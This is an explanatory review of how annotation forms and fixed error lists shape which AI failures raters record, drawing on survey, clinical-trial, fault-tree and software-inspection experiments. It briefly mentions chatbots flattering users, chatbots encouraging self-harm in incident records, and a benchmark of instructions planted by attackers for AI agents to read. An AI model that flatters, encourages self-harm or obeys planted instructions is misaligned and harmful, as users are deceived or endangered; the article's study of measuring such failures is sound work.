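# How annotation interfaces and fixed error taxonomies shape which AI failures raters notice and record

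## Raters, error lists and the steps from a failure to a record

Annotation means attaching judgments to data so that developers can use them to train a computer system or measure how well it performs. With chatbots and other generative AI systems, much of this work consists of reading the system's output and recording what is wrong with it. The people who do it are called annotators, labellers, AI trainers or quality raters. Here, *rater* covers all of them, as well as language models that do the same job.

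Raters usually work through an annotation interface, which is everything they see and click, including the questions, the answer options and their order, the screen layout and any prefilled answers. Many interfaces contain an error taxonomy, a fixed list of error types into which raters must sort the faults they find. Whoever writes the list does so before the outputs arrive, and so has to guess which faults will appear.

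### Who rates, and where the ratings go

Much of the human work goes to contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of people whom OpenAI pays to read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of replies. They are told to escalate anything with "potential safety concerns". Google has thousands of raters through the contractor GlobalLogic, and one of them described doing dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each, according to Guardian reporting quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Some jobs come with a short list of faults to check for. A journalist interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* checks AI-generated videos for clarity, visual artifacts, surreal-looking errors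 and inappropriate content.

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those who receive an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. The sample is small and both organizations campaign on behalf of these workers, so the percentages are a rough indication at best.

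Language models now do much of the same work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, described models as taking on a role that humans once filled, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes their growing part in collecting preference judgments. The distinction between human and model raters is not always clear. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for having an AI do the rating.

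The ratings feed training first of all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning with human feedback. Raters rank several outputs, the developer combines the rankings, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict them, and the developer then adjusts the main model so that it produces outputs with higher predicted scores. A newer variant uses a rubric, a list of criteria that is often specific to one task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

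r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight. A failure that lowers no listed score leaves the sum unchanged, so training does nothing to discourage it.

Judgments of the same kind inform decisions about whether a model is fit for release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before deployment cover the failures that the testers anticipated. After release, providers run automated classifiers on inputs and outputs, slower classifiers on whatever the first ones flag, and periodic checks on the logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, still reported 38.3% of the incidents. Finally, editors or language models sort press articles and other reports into the incident records used for public statistics.

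### One output on three forms

In an invented example, a patient pastes a hospital discharge letter into a chatbot and asks for a summary in plain words. The summary gives the new medicine and its dose correctly but leaves out the instruction to stop taking an older one.

Suppose the rater's form is a free comment box. A rater who compares the summary with the letter can write that the stop instruction is missing and that this is dangerous, while a rater in a hurry can write "fine". Somebody must later read the comments and group them before counting anything.

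Now suppose the form is a list with five boxes: factual error, harmful content, off topic, poor style, and none of these. The rater who spotted the missing line has no box for an omission. Every statement in the summary is true, and none is harmful. One careful rater may tick "factual error", another "harmful content", and a third, reading the options literally, "none of these".

With an overall score from 0 to 100, the same rater can take thirty points off for the omission, but a reader who sees the 70 can't tell whether the deduction was for an omission or for bad grammar.

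In another common design, raters highlight faulty passages, but they cannot highlight text that is missing. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had to add a special tag for omissions to their scheme for marking translation errors.

### Four steps

On any form with categories, a failure becomes a count only if the rater does four things. The rater has to notice it, judge it to be a fault and not an acceptable choice, find a category for it, and submit the record. For failures of type i, the expected number of records is

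Rᵢ = Nᵢ × aᵢ × bᵢ × cᵢ × dᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of such failures in the outputs that raters examined, and a, b, c and d are the probabilities of passing the four steps in that order. Each probability is conditional on having passed the steps before it, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. Mild losses add up quickly. With a probability of 0.8 at every step, only 41% of the failures reach the record.

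The idea has precedents in survey research and AI incident monitoring. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, treated a survey answer as the product of four stages, from interpreting the question to giving a response. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel that incidents pass through to enter a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note that biases at successive stages multiply.

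Losses can occur at any of the four steps. At the noticing step, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up (2025)* reports that human raters evaluating healthcare chatbots penalised missing information and subtle factual errors that model judges tended to overlook, although the model judges agreed with one another. Flattery is more of a problem at the second step. A rater may notice that a reply flatters the user but take this for good manners, unless the instructions call it a fault, as some of the OpenAI documents that Cox saw do. Submission can fail for practical reasons, such as an expired timer or an escalation procedure that takes longer than the task pays for.

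The formula is only a way to account for recorded failures, and it omits some things, such as false alarms. Raters also record faults that are not there, which adds to the counts.

### Where an unlisted failure lands

The third step needs more detail, because a failure without a category of its own does not simply vanish. It can go into a listed category that more or less fits, into the residual category ("other" or "none of these"), or nowhere. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability that a rater who has judged a type-i failure to be a fault puts it in category j. For each type of failure these probabilities, together with the probability of "nowhere", sum to one. The expected number of records in category j is then

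Rⱼ = Σᵢ Nᵢ × aᵢ × bᵢ × qᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

so the count under any heading can be a mixture of several kinds of failure.

In an invented example of how much this can matter, raters examine outputs that contain 200 failures, and the count falls at the first two steps as follows.

| Kind of failure (invented numbers) | Failures present | Raters notice | Raters judge it a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 80 | 60 | 48 |
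| Omission | 60 | 30 | 24 |
| Flattery | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong tone | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 137 | 100 |

Taxonomy A lists false statements, wrong tone and "other". Taxonomy B lists false statements, omissions, flattery and "other". When a fault has its own category, raters always file it there. Under A, they file half of the omissions as false statements and a quarter as "other", and leave the remaining quarter unfiled. They treat flattery the same way, except that they file half of it as wrong tone. Under B, no listed category resembles wrong tone, so raters file half of those faults as "other" and leave the rest unfiled. Raters who choose "other" have to type an explanation, and half of them give up before submitting. Raters submit every fault they file under a named category.

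| Category (invented numbers) | Failures present | Records under A | Records under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Omission | 60 | not listed | 24 |
| Flattery | 40 | not listed | 16 |
| Wrong tone | 20 | 20 | not listed |
| Other | – | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 85 | 91 |

A team with the first set of records would conclude that 71% of its failures are false statements and would probably invest in fact-checking. In the second set, false statements make up 53% of the records and omissions make up a quarter. The true share of false statements is 40%. The two sets have similar totals, 85 and 91, so comparing the totals would not reveal the different mix of failures.

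Under A, the count of 20 for wrong tone matches the true number only by accident. Eight of those records are flattery, and eight real failures of tone are missing. Comparing totals with known true counts would not reveal this error, so someone would have to check the individual outputs.

A well-kept "other" category at least shows which failures a list doesn't cover. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents, systems that act through software tools. They mapped the records to a standard list of agent security risks and explicitly marked 36 as outside its scope. Lists also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues remark that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy based on AI methods and drawn up before the transformer, the design behind current language models.

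### What a low count can mean

Ten records of a failure could represent 20 failures if half of them get through all four steps, or 1,000 if one in a hundred does, and one cannot tell which from the records alone. If a form has no place for a failure, the count is zero however many occur. A low count can therefore mean that the failure is rare, that raters do not see it, or that they have no way to report it.

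Test suites can produce the third kind of zero. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Kumar and colleagues found that every case depends on an attacker, while their own registry includes 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would record no failures that occurred without an attacker, however often they happened.

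Legal definitions have the same effect. The European Commission has drafted a template for reporting serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, does not cover near misses. Other high-risk industries deliberately collect near misses because they reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt.

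Public incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count? (2026)* warns that incident databases depend on media coverage, and so miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Mengesha and colleagues add that a raw count combines the readiness to report, the amount of use and the rate of harm per use. The last two are both part of Nᵢ in the formula. Their search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the later entries covered many conversations at once, and the twelve together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances. The rise is sixfold if entries are counted and at least five thousandfold if instances are counted, but neither figure shows whether chatbots had become more dangerous per conversation.

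### How a form could change what raters see

In the worked example, the two taxonomies changed only the sorting and submission steps. A form may also change what raters notice and what they accept as a fault. Four psychological mechanisms could produce these effects.

*Satisficing* is settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) describes it as skipping or shortening the steps of understanding a question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and choosing a response. According to Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) in *Annotation Sensitivity*, survey respondents even give incorrect answers if that shortens the questionnaire. *Anchoring* is judging too close to a value or label seen first, which Kern and colleagues consider a risk when raters review labels suggested by a machine. An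 *attentional set* is a readiness to see what one is looking for, which makes other things easier to miss. *Availability* is judging by what comes easily to mind, which tends to be something vivid, recent or recently mentioned.

| | Lists | Layouts | Defaults and suggested labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Raters take the first category that roughly fits and avoid "other" if it means typing | The more clicks each fault costs, the fewer faults raters record | Raters leave a tolerable default alone |
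| Anchoring | The first category a rater considers colours the judgment of the rest | A score or label shown early pulls later judgments towards it | Raters who do change a suggested value change it too little |
| Attentional set | Raters find more listed faults and fewer unlisted ones | Highlights draw the search towards some passages and away from others | A suggested fault leads raters to look for more of its kind |
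| Availability | Listed faults come to mind; without a list, raters report the memorable ones | Examples on the screen count for more than examples in a separate manual | A suggested label makes its own type easier to think of on later items |

Satisficing and attentional set both imply that raters will leave unlisted faults out of their records, so the two are hard to tell apart from records alone. If satisficing is the cause, more time and better pay should lead raters to record these faults, whereas with attentional set even a diligent rater with plenty of time will still miss them.

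A list can also help raters by bringing kinds of error to mind. Few people reading a fluent summary will think to ask what it leaves out, and a box marked "omission" reminds them to check. A list may well increase the number of faults raters find while narrowing the range of those faults, but experiments are needed to measure the size of each effect.

It is less clear how far any of this applies to language models. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* compares models that favour options by their position in a list with people who do the same, and suggests shuffling the options. Shuffling may work for both, but models do not get tired or bored, so similar patterns of answers may have different causes.

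### Applying a list or saying what one sees

Choosing an annotation form also means deciding what raters are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In *prescriptive* labelling, raters apply one standard that the designers have written down, and their own opinions are unwanted. A company needs this approach to enforce a content policy. In *descriptive* labelling, raters report what they themselves see or believe, and differences between them are part of the result. A researcher needs this approach to learn what different people find hateful. Kocmi and colleagues classify error taxonomies as prescriptive and the free marking of faulty passages as descriptive.

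To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of twenty people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who gave their personal view reached 0.20, and people with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The third group had the prescriptive question and a short definition but no guidelines, and reached only 0.15, so official-sounding wording alone did not produce a common standard. An error list that defines each category in one line may have the same problem, with each rater privately deciding what "factual error" covers.

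Even long guidelines have gaps. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators, and accept that raters must use their own judgment in cases the rules don't cover. How raters handle those cases depends partly on how the designers check their work. Coyne observes that scoring raters against the designers' own answers fits a view of raters as merely extending the designers' judgment to new cases. A rater scored this way risks being marked down for reporting something outside the error list.

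For prescriptive work, Röttger and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between raters as a call to action, since it points to a careless rater or a faulty guideline. This advice is sound for faults that the list covers fully or partly, as when two raters put the missing stop instruction in different boxes. It doesn't help with a fault that no rater thinks to record, because the raters all leave the same boxes empty and so show no disagreement.

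## Experiments comparing open questions with fixed lists

When every rater works from the same list, the records cannot show which faults the list kept out. Survey researchers avoid this problem with a split-ballot experiment, in which comparable groups answer different versions of a question. If one version is open and the other closed, the difference between the answers shows what the list changed. Medical researchers have made similar comparisons with questions about side effects, and psychologists with diagrams of things that can go wrong.

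### Answers that disappear when people get a list

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment by Schuman and Presser on what people most prefer in a job. In the closed version, respondents chose from a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Only 1% of answers to the closed version fell outside these categories, compared with nearly 60% in the open version. Many people answering the open version wanted to like their job, do pleasant work or have good working conditions, none of which were on the card.

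The card affected some of the listed answers more than others. Income and job security drew almost the same shares in both versions. But 17.2% chose advancement from the card, while only 1.8% mentioned promotion unprompted, and accomplishment was nearly three times as popular as its closest equivalent among the open answers. Many people who would have said "enjoyable work" probably chose accomplishment as the closest option. An analyst with only the closed answers could not have known that the advancement figure depended much more on the format than the income figure did.

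The list may simply have been poor, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new list based on the open answers and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said in the open version.

A poll after the 2008 US presidential election produced a similar result, although its closed version was less restrictive. Respondents heard five issues in random order and could volunteer another. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 8% did so, while 43% of those asked the open question named an issue outside the five. Dewey, in *Other Problems with Polls*, cites an even larger gap from Schuman and Presser's work, in answers to a question about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life.

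| Question | Answer | Closed version | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most preferred in a job | Anything not on the list | 1% | nearly 60% |
| | Accomplishment (open: stimulating work) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| | Advancement (open: promotion) | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Issue that decided one's vote, 2008 | Anything not on the list | 8% | 43% |
| | The economy | 58% | 35% |
| Most important for children | To think for themselves | 61.5% | 4.6% |

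It is harder to say which version is closer to the truth. People may fail to mention something because it doesn't matter to them or because it doesn't occur to them. In Dewey's example, few people asked to name the most important events of the 20th century mention the invention of the computer, but many choose it from a list, and it would be odd to call their choice a mistake. But *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) reports an experiment in which open answers did, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that closed answers sometimes classify respondents more accurately, provided the list is well made.

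Open questions also have faults. Pew Research Center notes that people skip them more often than closed ones. Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's work quotes their warning that the wording of an open question can unintentionally narrow the answers. Schuman and Presser found no strong support for the idea that open questions are superior, but thought it would be a serious mistake to drop them.

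The survey questions about jobs and votes allowed only one answer, so anyone who chose a listed answer could not also give an unlisted one. A rater marking errors who can tick several boxes and add a comment can record both, and will probably leave out fewer unlisted faults than the table suggests.

Schuman and Presser found that a question's form sometimes affects groups differently. This matters because experienced survey analysts distrust raw percentages and prefer to compare groups, assuming that the form's effect is the same in each group and cancels out. On the closed job question, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open question showed no such difference. In the later experiments, better-educated people were less likely to choose job security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear link with education. Developers who compare AI models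 could face the same problem, because two models could differ on one error list and look alike on another, even if the same raters used each list for both models.

### How people use "other"

The 2008 poll had a residual category of a kind, since respondents could volunteer an issue, but few of them did.

People are more likely to give an answer when it is offered to them. In another experiment that Kalton and Schuman review, interviewers asked for views on proposed laws that few people, if any, could have heard of. When respondents had to volunteer that they did not know, 30% gave an opinion. When interviewers offered "no opinion" as an option, 10% or fewer did. Raters may also be more willing to use an "other" box on the screen than to add a comment that the instructions merely permit. The comparison is loose, because saying "no opinion" takes less effort than describing a new kind of fault.

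People put too little in an "other" category, even when it is visible. The best evidence comes from experiments with *fault trees*, diagrams that group everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers use them to study the reliability of nuclear reactors and spacecraft. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people respond when some branches are missing.

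In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) retells the main experiment as a warning to CIA analysts. Experienced mechanics saw a fault tree that sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same using a tree with three of the branches removed.

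Removing a branch from the diagram does not make the fault any rarer, so if the full-tree group put M cases in the three removed branches and O cases under "all other problems", the group with the shorter tree should have put O + M cases under "all other problems". The category grew by only about half of M. Suppose the three branches hold 40 of the 100 cases. The second group would move 20 of them to "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the remaining branches, making those branches look more important than they are.

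People who were not mechanics did much worse. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they too failed to adjust completely for the missing branches. Expert raters would therefore partly protect against an incomplete list, at least when they estimate how common different faults are.

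Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Error taxonomies that are detailed in one area and coarse in another could have a similar effect. A list with separate entries for wrong names, dates and numbers may make factual errors seem more frequent than a list with a single entry for all three.

### Why the missing branches get too little

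People may put too few cases under "all other problems" for at least three reasons. Causes missing from the page may not come to mind (availability). Some causes could fit either a listed branch or "all other problems" (ambiguity). A corroded battery cable, for example, might count as a battery problem, a starting problem or something else. People may also assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, so little is left over (credibility).

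Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They varied the credibility of the story behind the fault tree, had people generate causes to isolate availability, and had them sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad source of error. Ambiguity added to the error wherever the designers could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though the participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

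These explanations call for different remedies. If credibility had been the problem, designers could have told people that the list was incomplete. If the problem is availability, such a warning will probably do little, because it doesn't bring any particular missing cause to mind. An exercise that makes people think of causes should work better. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found some evidence of this in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), where managers made better estimates after generating extra causes themselves. Designers of an error form could copy the exercise by asking raters to write down a few possible faults before they see the list. Ambiguity calls for clearer definitions and examples of borderline cases.

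Participants in all these experiments estimated how often things go wrong, and none had a broken car to inspect. The results therefore apply most directly to people who plan tests or decide which failures deserve attention, and who may underrate whatever their taxonomy leaves out. They apply less directly to raters, who read an actual output that may bring an unlisted fault to mind.

### Checklists and reports of side effects

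Drug trials supply the strongest evidence that lists help. Researchers rely on participants to report symptoms such as nausea or low mood. They can ask an open question, such as "How have you been feeling?", or go through a checklist of symptoms. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking. The studies counted adverse events, which are any medical problems that occur after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused them.

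Eight of the studies gave different questions to different groups. For some of these, Allen and colleagues could calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (share reporting at least one event when asked an open question) / (share reporting at least one event on a checklist)

A ratio of 1 would mean that both methods found the same number of people with a problem. The actual ratios ranged from 0.12 to 0.64. If 50 out of 100 people report a problem on a checklist, these ratios mean that between 6 and 32 would report one in answer to an open question. The study designs differed too much for the reviewers to combine the figures into one average, but checklists nearly always picked up more. The one exception among these eight studies concerned suicide attempts, which open questions picked up more often.

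A randomized trial by Bent and colleagues (2006) is among the more reliable of the eight, because a computer generated the random allocation and the staff could not foresee it. Patients with an enlarged prostate either answered one of two differently worded open questions or filled in a checklist. Those given the checklist reported more events, and the number reported did not differ between the two open questions.

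The other 25 studies used more than one method with the same people, usually starting with the open question. Here too, the checklists nearly always added events, and how many depended on the items listed. In a study of children's medication by Greenhill and colleagues (2004), a review of every body system increased the number of reports more than questions about the drug's known effects did. An error taxonomy based only on the failures a developer expects has the same weakness as the drug-specific questions.

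Frequent open questions can also outperform a checklist. De Vries and colleagues (2014) had participants keep a daily open diary and later fill in a checklist. On the checklist, participants reported only about a third of what they had recorded in the diary (33% sensitivity). Allen and colleagues attribute this to the daily entries, which left people little time to forget. Forgetting is less of a problem for raters, who usually have the output in front of them, but they too might record more if they commented after each paragraph instead of once at the end.

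### Whether the extra reports are correct

Collecting more reports is an improvement only if the reports are accurate. None of the side-effect studies had an independent record of what participants had experienced, so Allen and colleagues could not determine whether the checklists uncovered real symptoms or suggested imaginary ones.

Surveys of media use often show people a list of newspapers or programmes and ask which ones they looked at yesterday. Kalton and Schuman note that such lists increase how much activity people report, but that part of the increase may come from people who remember a real event and place it in the wrong period. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever they hear. In one experiment, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, but when other respondents were told that social conditions are more to blame than individuals,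 only 43.2% disagreed.

A study by Ciccolunghi and colleagues (1975), however, suggests that checklists do more than prompt people to say yes. Its checklist produced significantly more reports than an open question among people who were taking medicines, but not among people who were taking none. If prompting were the only effect, we would expect an increase in both groups. The evidence is weak because many of those invited did not return their forms.

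*Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality* (Pham, Roy and colleagues, 2009) provides a better test, since the researchers knew which answers were right. They described to French rheumatologists a fictitious woman with severe arthritis who was about to start a drug that can reactivate tuberculosis, and asked which checks the physicians would make first. They distributed three versions of the questionnaire at random. One had open questions, another listed 35 correct checks mixed with 38 plausible but unnecessary ones, and the third listed only the correct checks. All 350 questionnaires came back complete.

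| Share of physicians who named or ticked | Open questions | List with decoys | List of correct checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mandatory checks | 50.4% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Tuberculin skin test | 65.8% | 85.7% | 95.8% |
| All 21 checks on a longer official list | 0% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Blood sugar test (a decoy) | 0% | 40.3% | not listed |

The lists increased both correct and incorrect answers. When the list included decoys, roughly a third more physicians selected the skin test than with open questions, but 40.3% also ordered a blood sugar test that nobody had proposed unprompted. Another 26.1% wanted an unnecessary opinion from a lung specialist. An error taxonomy can have the same effect when it includes categories that rarely apply, because raters may start to find faults that match them.

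Some of the gap between the open and closed versions comes from vague answers rather than ignorance. Nearly three quarters of the physicians with open questions wrote "tuberculosis" when asked about other tests, without saying which test they meant, whereas a closed form requires a specific answer. But the open answers also contained useful steps that neither list included, such as telling the patient about possible adverse effects. The lists also did not make physicians thorough. Even when every option was correct, fewer than 6% ticked all 21 checks on the longer official list.

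Pham and colleagues concluded that closed questionnaires overestimate how well physicians perform, because physicians have no such list when they see real patients. For a developer who wants raters to find faults, it is an advantage that a list reminds them what to look for, as long as someone checks their reports for false alarms.

### What the open question finds

The number of reports does not measure how serious the events are. When asked how they have been, people seem to begin with what troubles them most. Ten of the studies in the Cochrane review asked the same people twice and examined the nature of the events. In six of them, the open question tended to bring out the more severe or bothersome events, and the checklist then added milder ones. Greenhill and colleagues found that 31% of the events from the open question led to some clinical action, compared with 12% of those from the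 drug-specific checklist and 15% of those from the review of body systems.

Open questions can miss serious problems. In a study by Rabkin and colleagues (1992), 61% of the events rated severe or very severe came from the checklist. The researchers suspected that their opening question had led participants to think they weren't being asked about mental and emotional symptoms. Schuman and Presser had warned about this kind of unintended narrowing. In a migraine study, 7.5% of participants rated a side effect as severe on the checklist after failing to mention it when asked openly.

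Sometimes both methods fail. A checklist, for example, does little to reveal problems that people are unwilling to report. Monteiro and colleagues (1987) interviewed psychiatric patients about sexual problems caused by their medication. Of those who described such problems, 36% had not reported them on an earlier checklist. The problems worried them, and some were secretly taking less of the drug.

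In *How experiences become data*, Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013) used three methods to question 18 people in South Africa and 80 in Tanzania who were taking part in trials of malaria and HIV drugs. Participants answered a general question and then a checklist, and 27 later had a long interview in which they also looked at photographs of common medicines.

| Reports | General question | Added by checklist | Added by interview |
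|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: adverse events | 23 | 20 | 1 |
| South Africa: medical histories | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| South Africa: treatments | 17 | 23 | 4 |
| Tanzania: adverse events | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanzania: medical histories | 285 | 245 | 15 |
| Tanzania: treatments | 196 | 2 | 9 |

The interviews uncovered only one further adverse event, but quite a few past illnesses and other medicines that both earlier methods had missed. The count could have been higher if everyone had been interviewed. All the adverse events that the checklists and interviews added were mild, and trial staff thought they were unlikely to be related to the study drug.

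The interviews were more valuable for the reasons people gave for leaving things out. Some had forgotten a problem, and others thought it irrelevant or feared the consequences of mentioning it. Some did not know what their medicine was called. By this account, to report something, a participant must recognise what the researchers want to know, consider whether to say it, and find a name for it. This is close to a rater's steps of noticing a fault, judging it and finding a category. A checklist mainly helps with recognition and naming, and does much less for someone who is afraid to answer.

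The South African volunteers worked hard to give the researchers what they needed, whereas the Tanzanian patients sometimes let the clinicians decide what was worth reporting. Some participants thought blood tests would detect illness better than their own answers. Raters who know that an automated check will also examine an output might report less for the same reason.

Like model evaluations, drug trials are often meant to compare two products. Results conflict on whether the method that collects more events is better at showing which drug is worse. Three studies in the Cochrane review found a significant difference between treatments only with a checklist, and another found one only with the open question. A long list may add so many minor or unrelated reports that a real difference becomes harder to see.

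### The trade-off

There is strong evidence that people report things more often when a list names them. The evidence comes from opinion polls, drug trials and a test of physicians, and it includes randomized comparisons. The effects are often large. The main uncertainty is how many of the additional reports are false.

The evidence that a list makes people less likely to notice or mention the things it omits is weaker and less direct. The job and election questions forced people to choose one answer, so an unlisted answer could go unrecorded even if the respondent had thought of it. In terms of the four steps, the loss may have occurred when people looked for a category rather than when they searched their minds. The fault-tree experiments do show that omitted causes fail to come to mind, but they compared a short list with a longer one, so they cannot show whether people with a short list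 think of fewer unlisted causes than people with no list. The side-effect studies don't help here, because most asked the open question before participants saw the checklist.

Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health* suggests that open and specific questions may complement each other and that trials should perhaps use both. The open question should come first, since Pew Research Center finds that people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat the ideas in them when they reach an open one. Using both takes more time. Most parents in Greenhill and colleagues' study were happy with the full review of body systems, but 74% of the clinicians said it took too long, and a rater with ten minutes per task might well find a full error checklist too slow.

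None of these studies involved AI outputs or used language models as respondents. Participants mostly reported their own opinions, symptoms or intentions, whereas raters have to search someone else's text for faults that may be well hidden. Experiments in which inspectors search objects for defects, with or without a checklist, are closer to what raters do.

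## Experiments with inspectors who search with and without a checklist

Software reviewers search documents for faults and radiologists search images, and researchers can compare what they report with a list of the faults present. Some researchers also track where people look, or ask them afterwards what they saw, which helps separate faults that people never noticed from faults they noticed but did not report.

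### Software reviewers with a narrow brief

In a software requirements inspection, reviewers read a document that describes what a planned system should do and list its faults. Porter, Votta and Basili compared three ways of reading (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995). Ad hoc reviewers searched however they liked. Checklist reviewers had detailed questions, such as whether the document defines all interfaces clearly. Scenario reviewers followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. In each three-person scenario team, one reviewer looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

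The reviewers were 48 graduate students. Each team inspected two documents, one for a system that monitors water levels (42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (26). Reviewers read alone for two hours, then met to compile a team list. The researchers planted no faults because the documents already had enough. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

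| Average share of known faults found by a team | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level document | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control document | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level document | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control document | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario teams found the most faults in every comparison. Checklist teams did no better than ad hoc teams, and among the professionals they did significantly worse, although professionals did only four inspections with each method.

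All reviewers in the checklist experiment, including the ad hoc group, received a taxonomy of eight fault types, four for missing information and four for incorrect, ambiguous or misplaced information. The experiment therefore tested whether detailed questions add anything to a plain error taxonomy, and they did not. It did not test how people search without any list, so its result need not contradict the drug trials, in which checklists nearly always produced more reports.

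The scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reports that scenario reviewers found significantly more of the faults their procedures targeted than ad hoc and checklist reviewers did, and about as many of the others. This is evidence against the idea that a narrow brief makes reviewers miss faults outside it.

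The reporting form may be part of the reason. Reviewers described each fault in their own words and could enter faults outside their scenario. The procedures also made them work closely with the text, which probably exposed them to other faults. But student teams without scenarios missed about two thirds of the known faults, so scenario reviewers could neglect much of the document and still match them.

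At their meetings, professional teams identified 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but dropped 6.7% that a member had already written down. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may convince reviewers that something they wrote down isn't a fault, or that reviewers forget why they thought it was. AI developers who ask raters to agree on a joint record could lose correct reports in the same way.

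### What the replications found

Other groups reused the two documents, with mixed results. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no advantage for scenarios among 30 students in Bari, even for the faults they targeted. A Scottish replication with 50 students found an advantage for the cruise control document only, and a Swedish one with 24 students found none. The Swedish team also added faults to the official list, which showed that the original list was incomplete.

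In a meta-analysis described by Regnell and colleagues, Hayes (1999) found that the results varied too much to reflect a single underlying effect. Hayes suggested that the American participants knew the notation better and were more used to cars with cruise control, but had no data to test either idea. None of the replications that Regnell and colleagues summarise found that scenario reviewers were worse at spotting faults that their scenarios didn't cover, though not all examined this.

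In a related method, reviewers read as a user, a designer or a tester of the future system. Regnell and colleagues assigned these perspectives to 30 students, ten to each, and the faults the groups found largely overlapped. In each of the two documents, reviewers found 24 different faults, ten of which were found by all three groups. The perspectives did not direct reviewers to particular faults or blind them to others.

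However, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Regnell and colleagues checked their statistical test in a simulation and found it reliable only when reviewers using one perspective were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to find a fault than reviewers using another. That gap is large when the average reviewer finds 25% of the faults.

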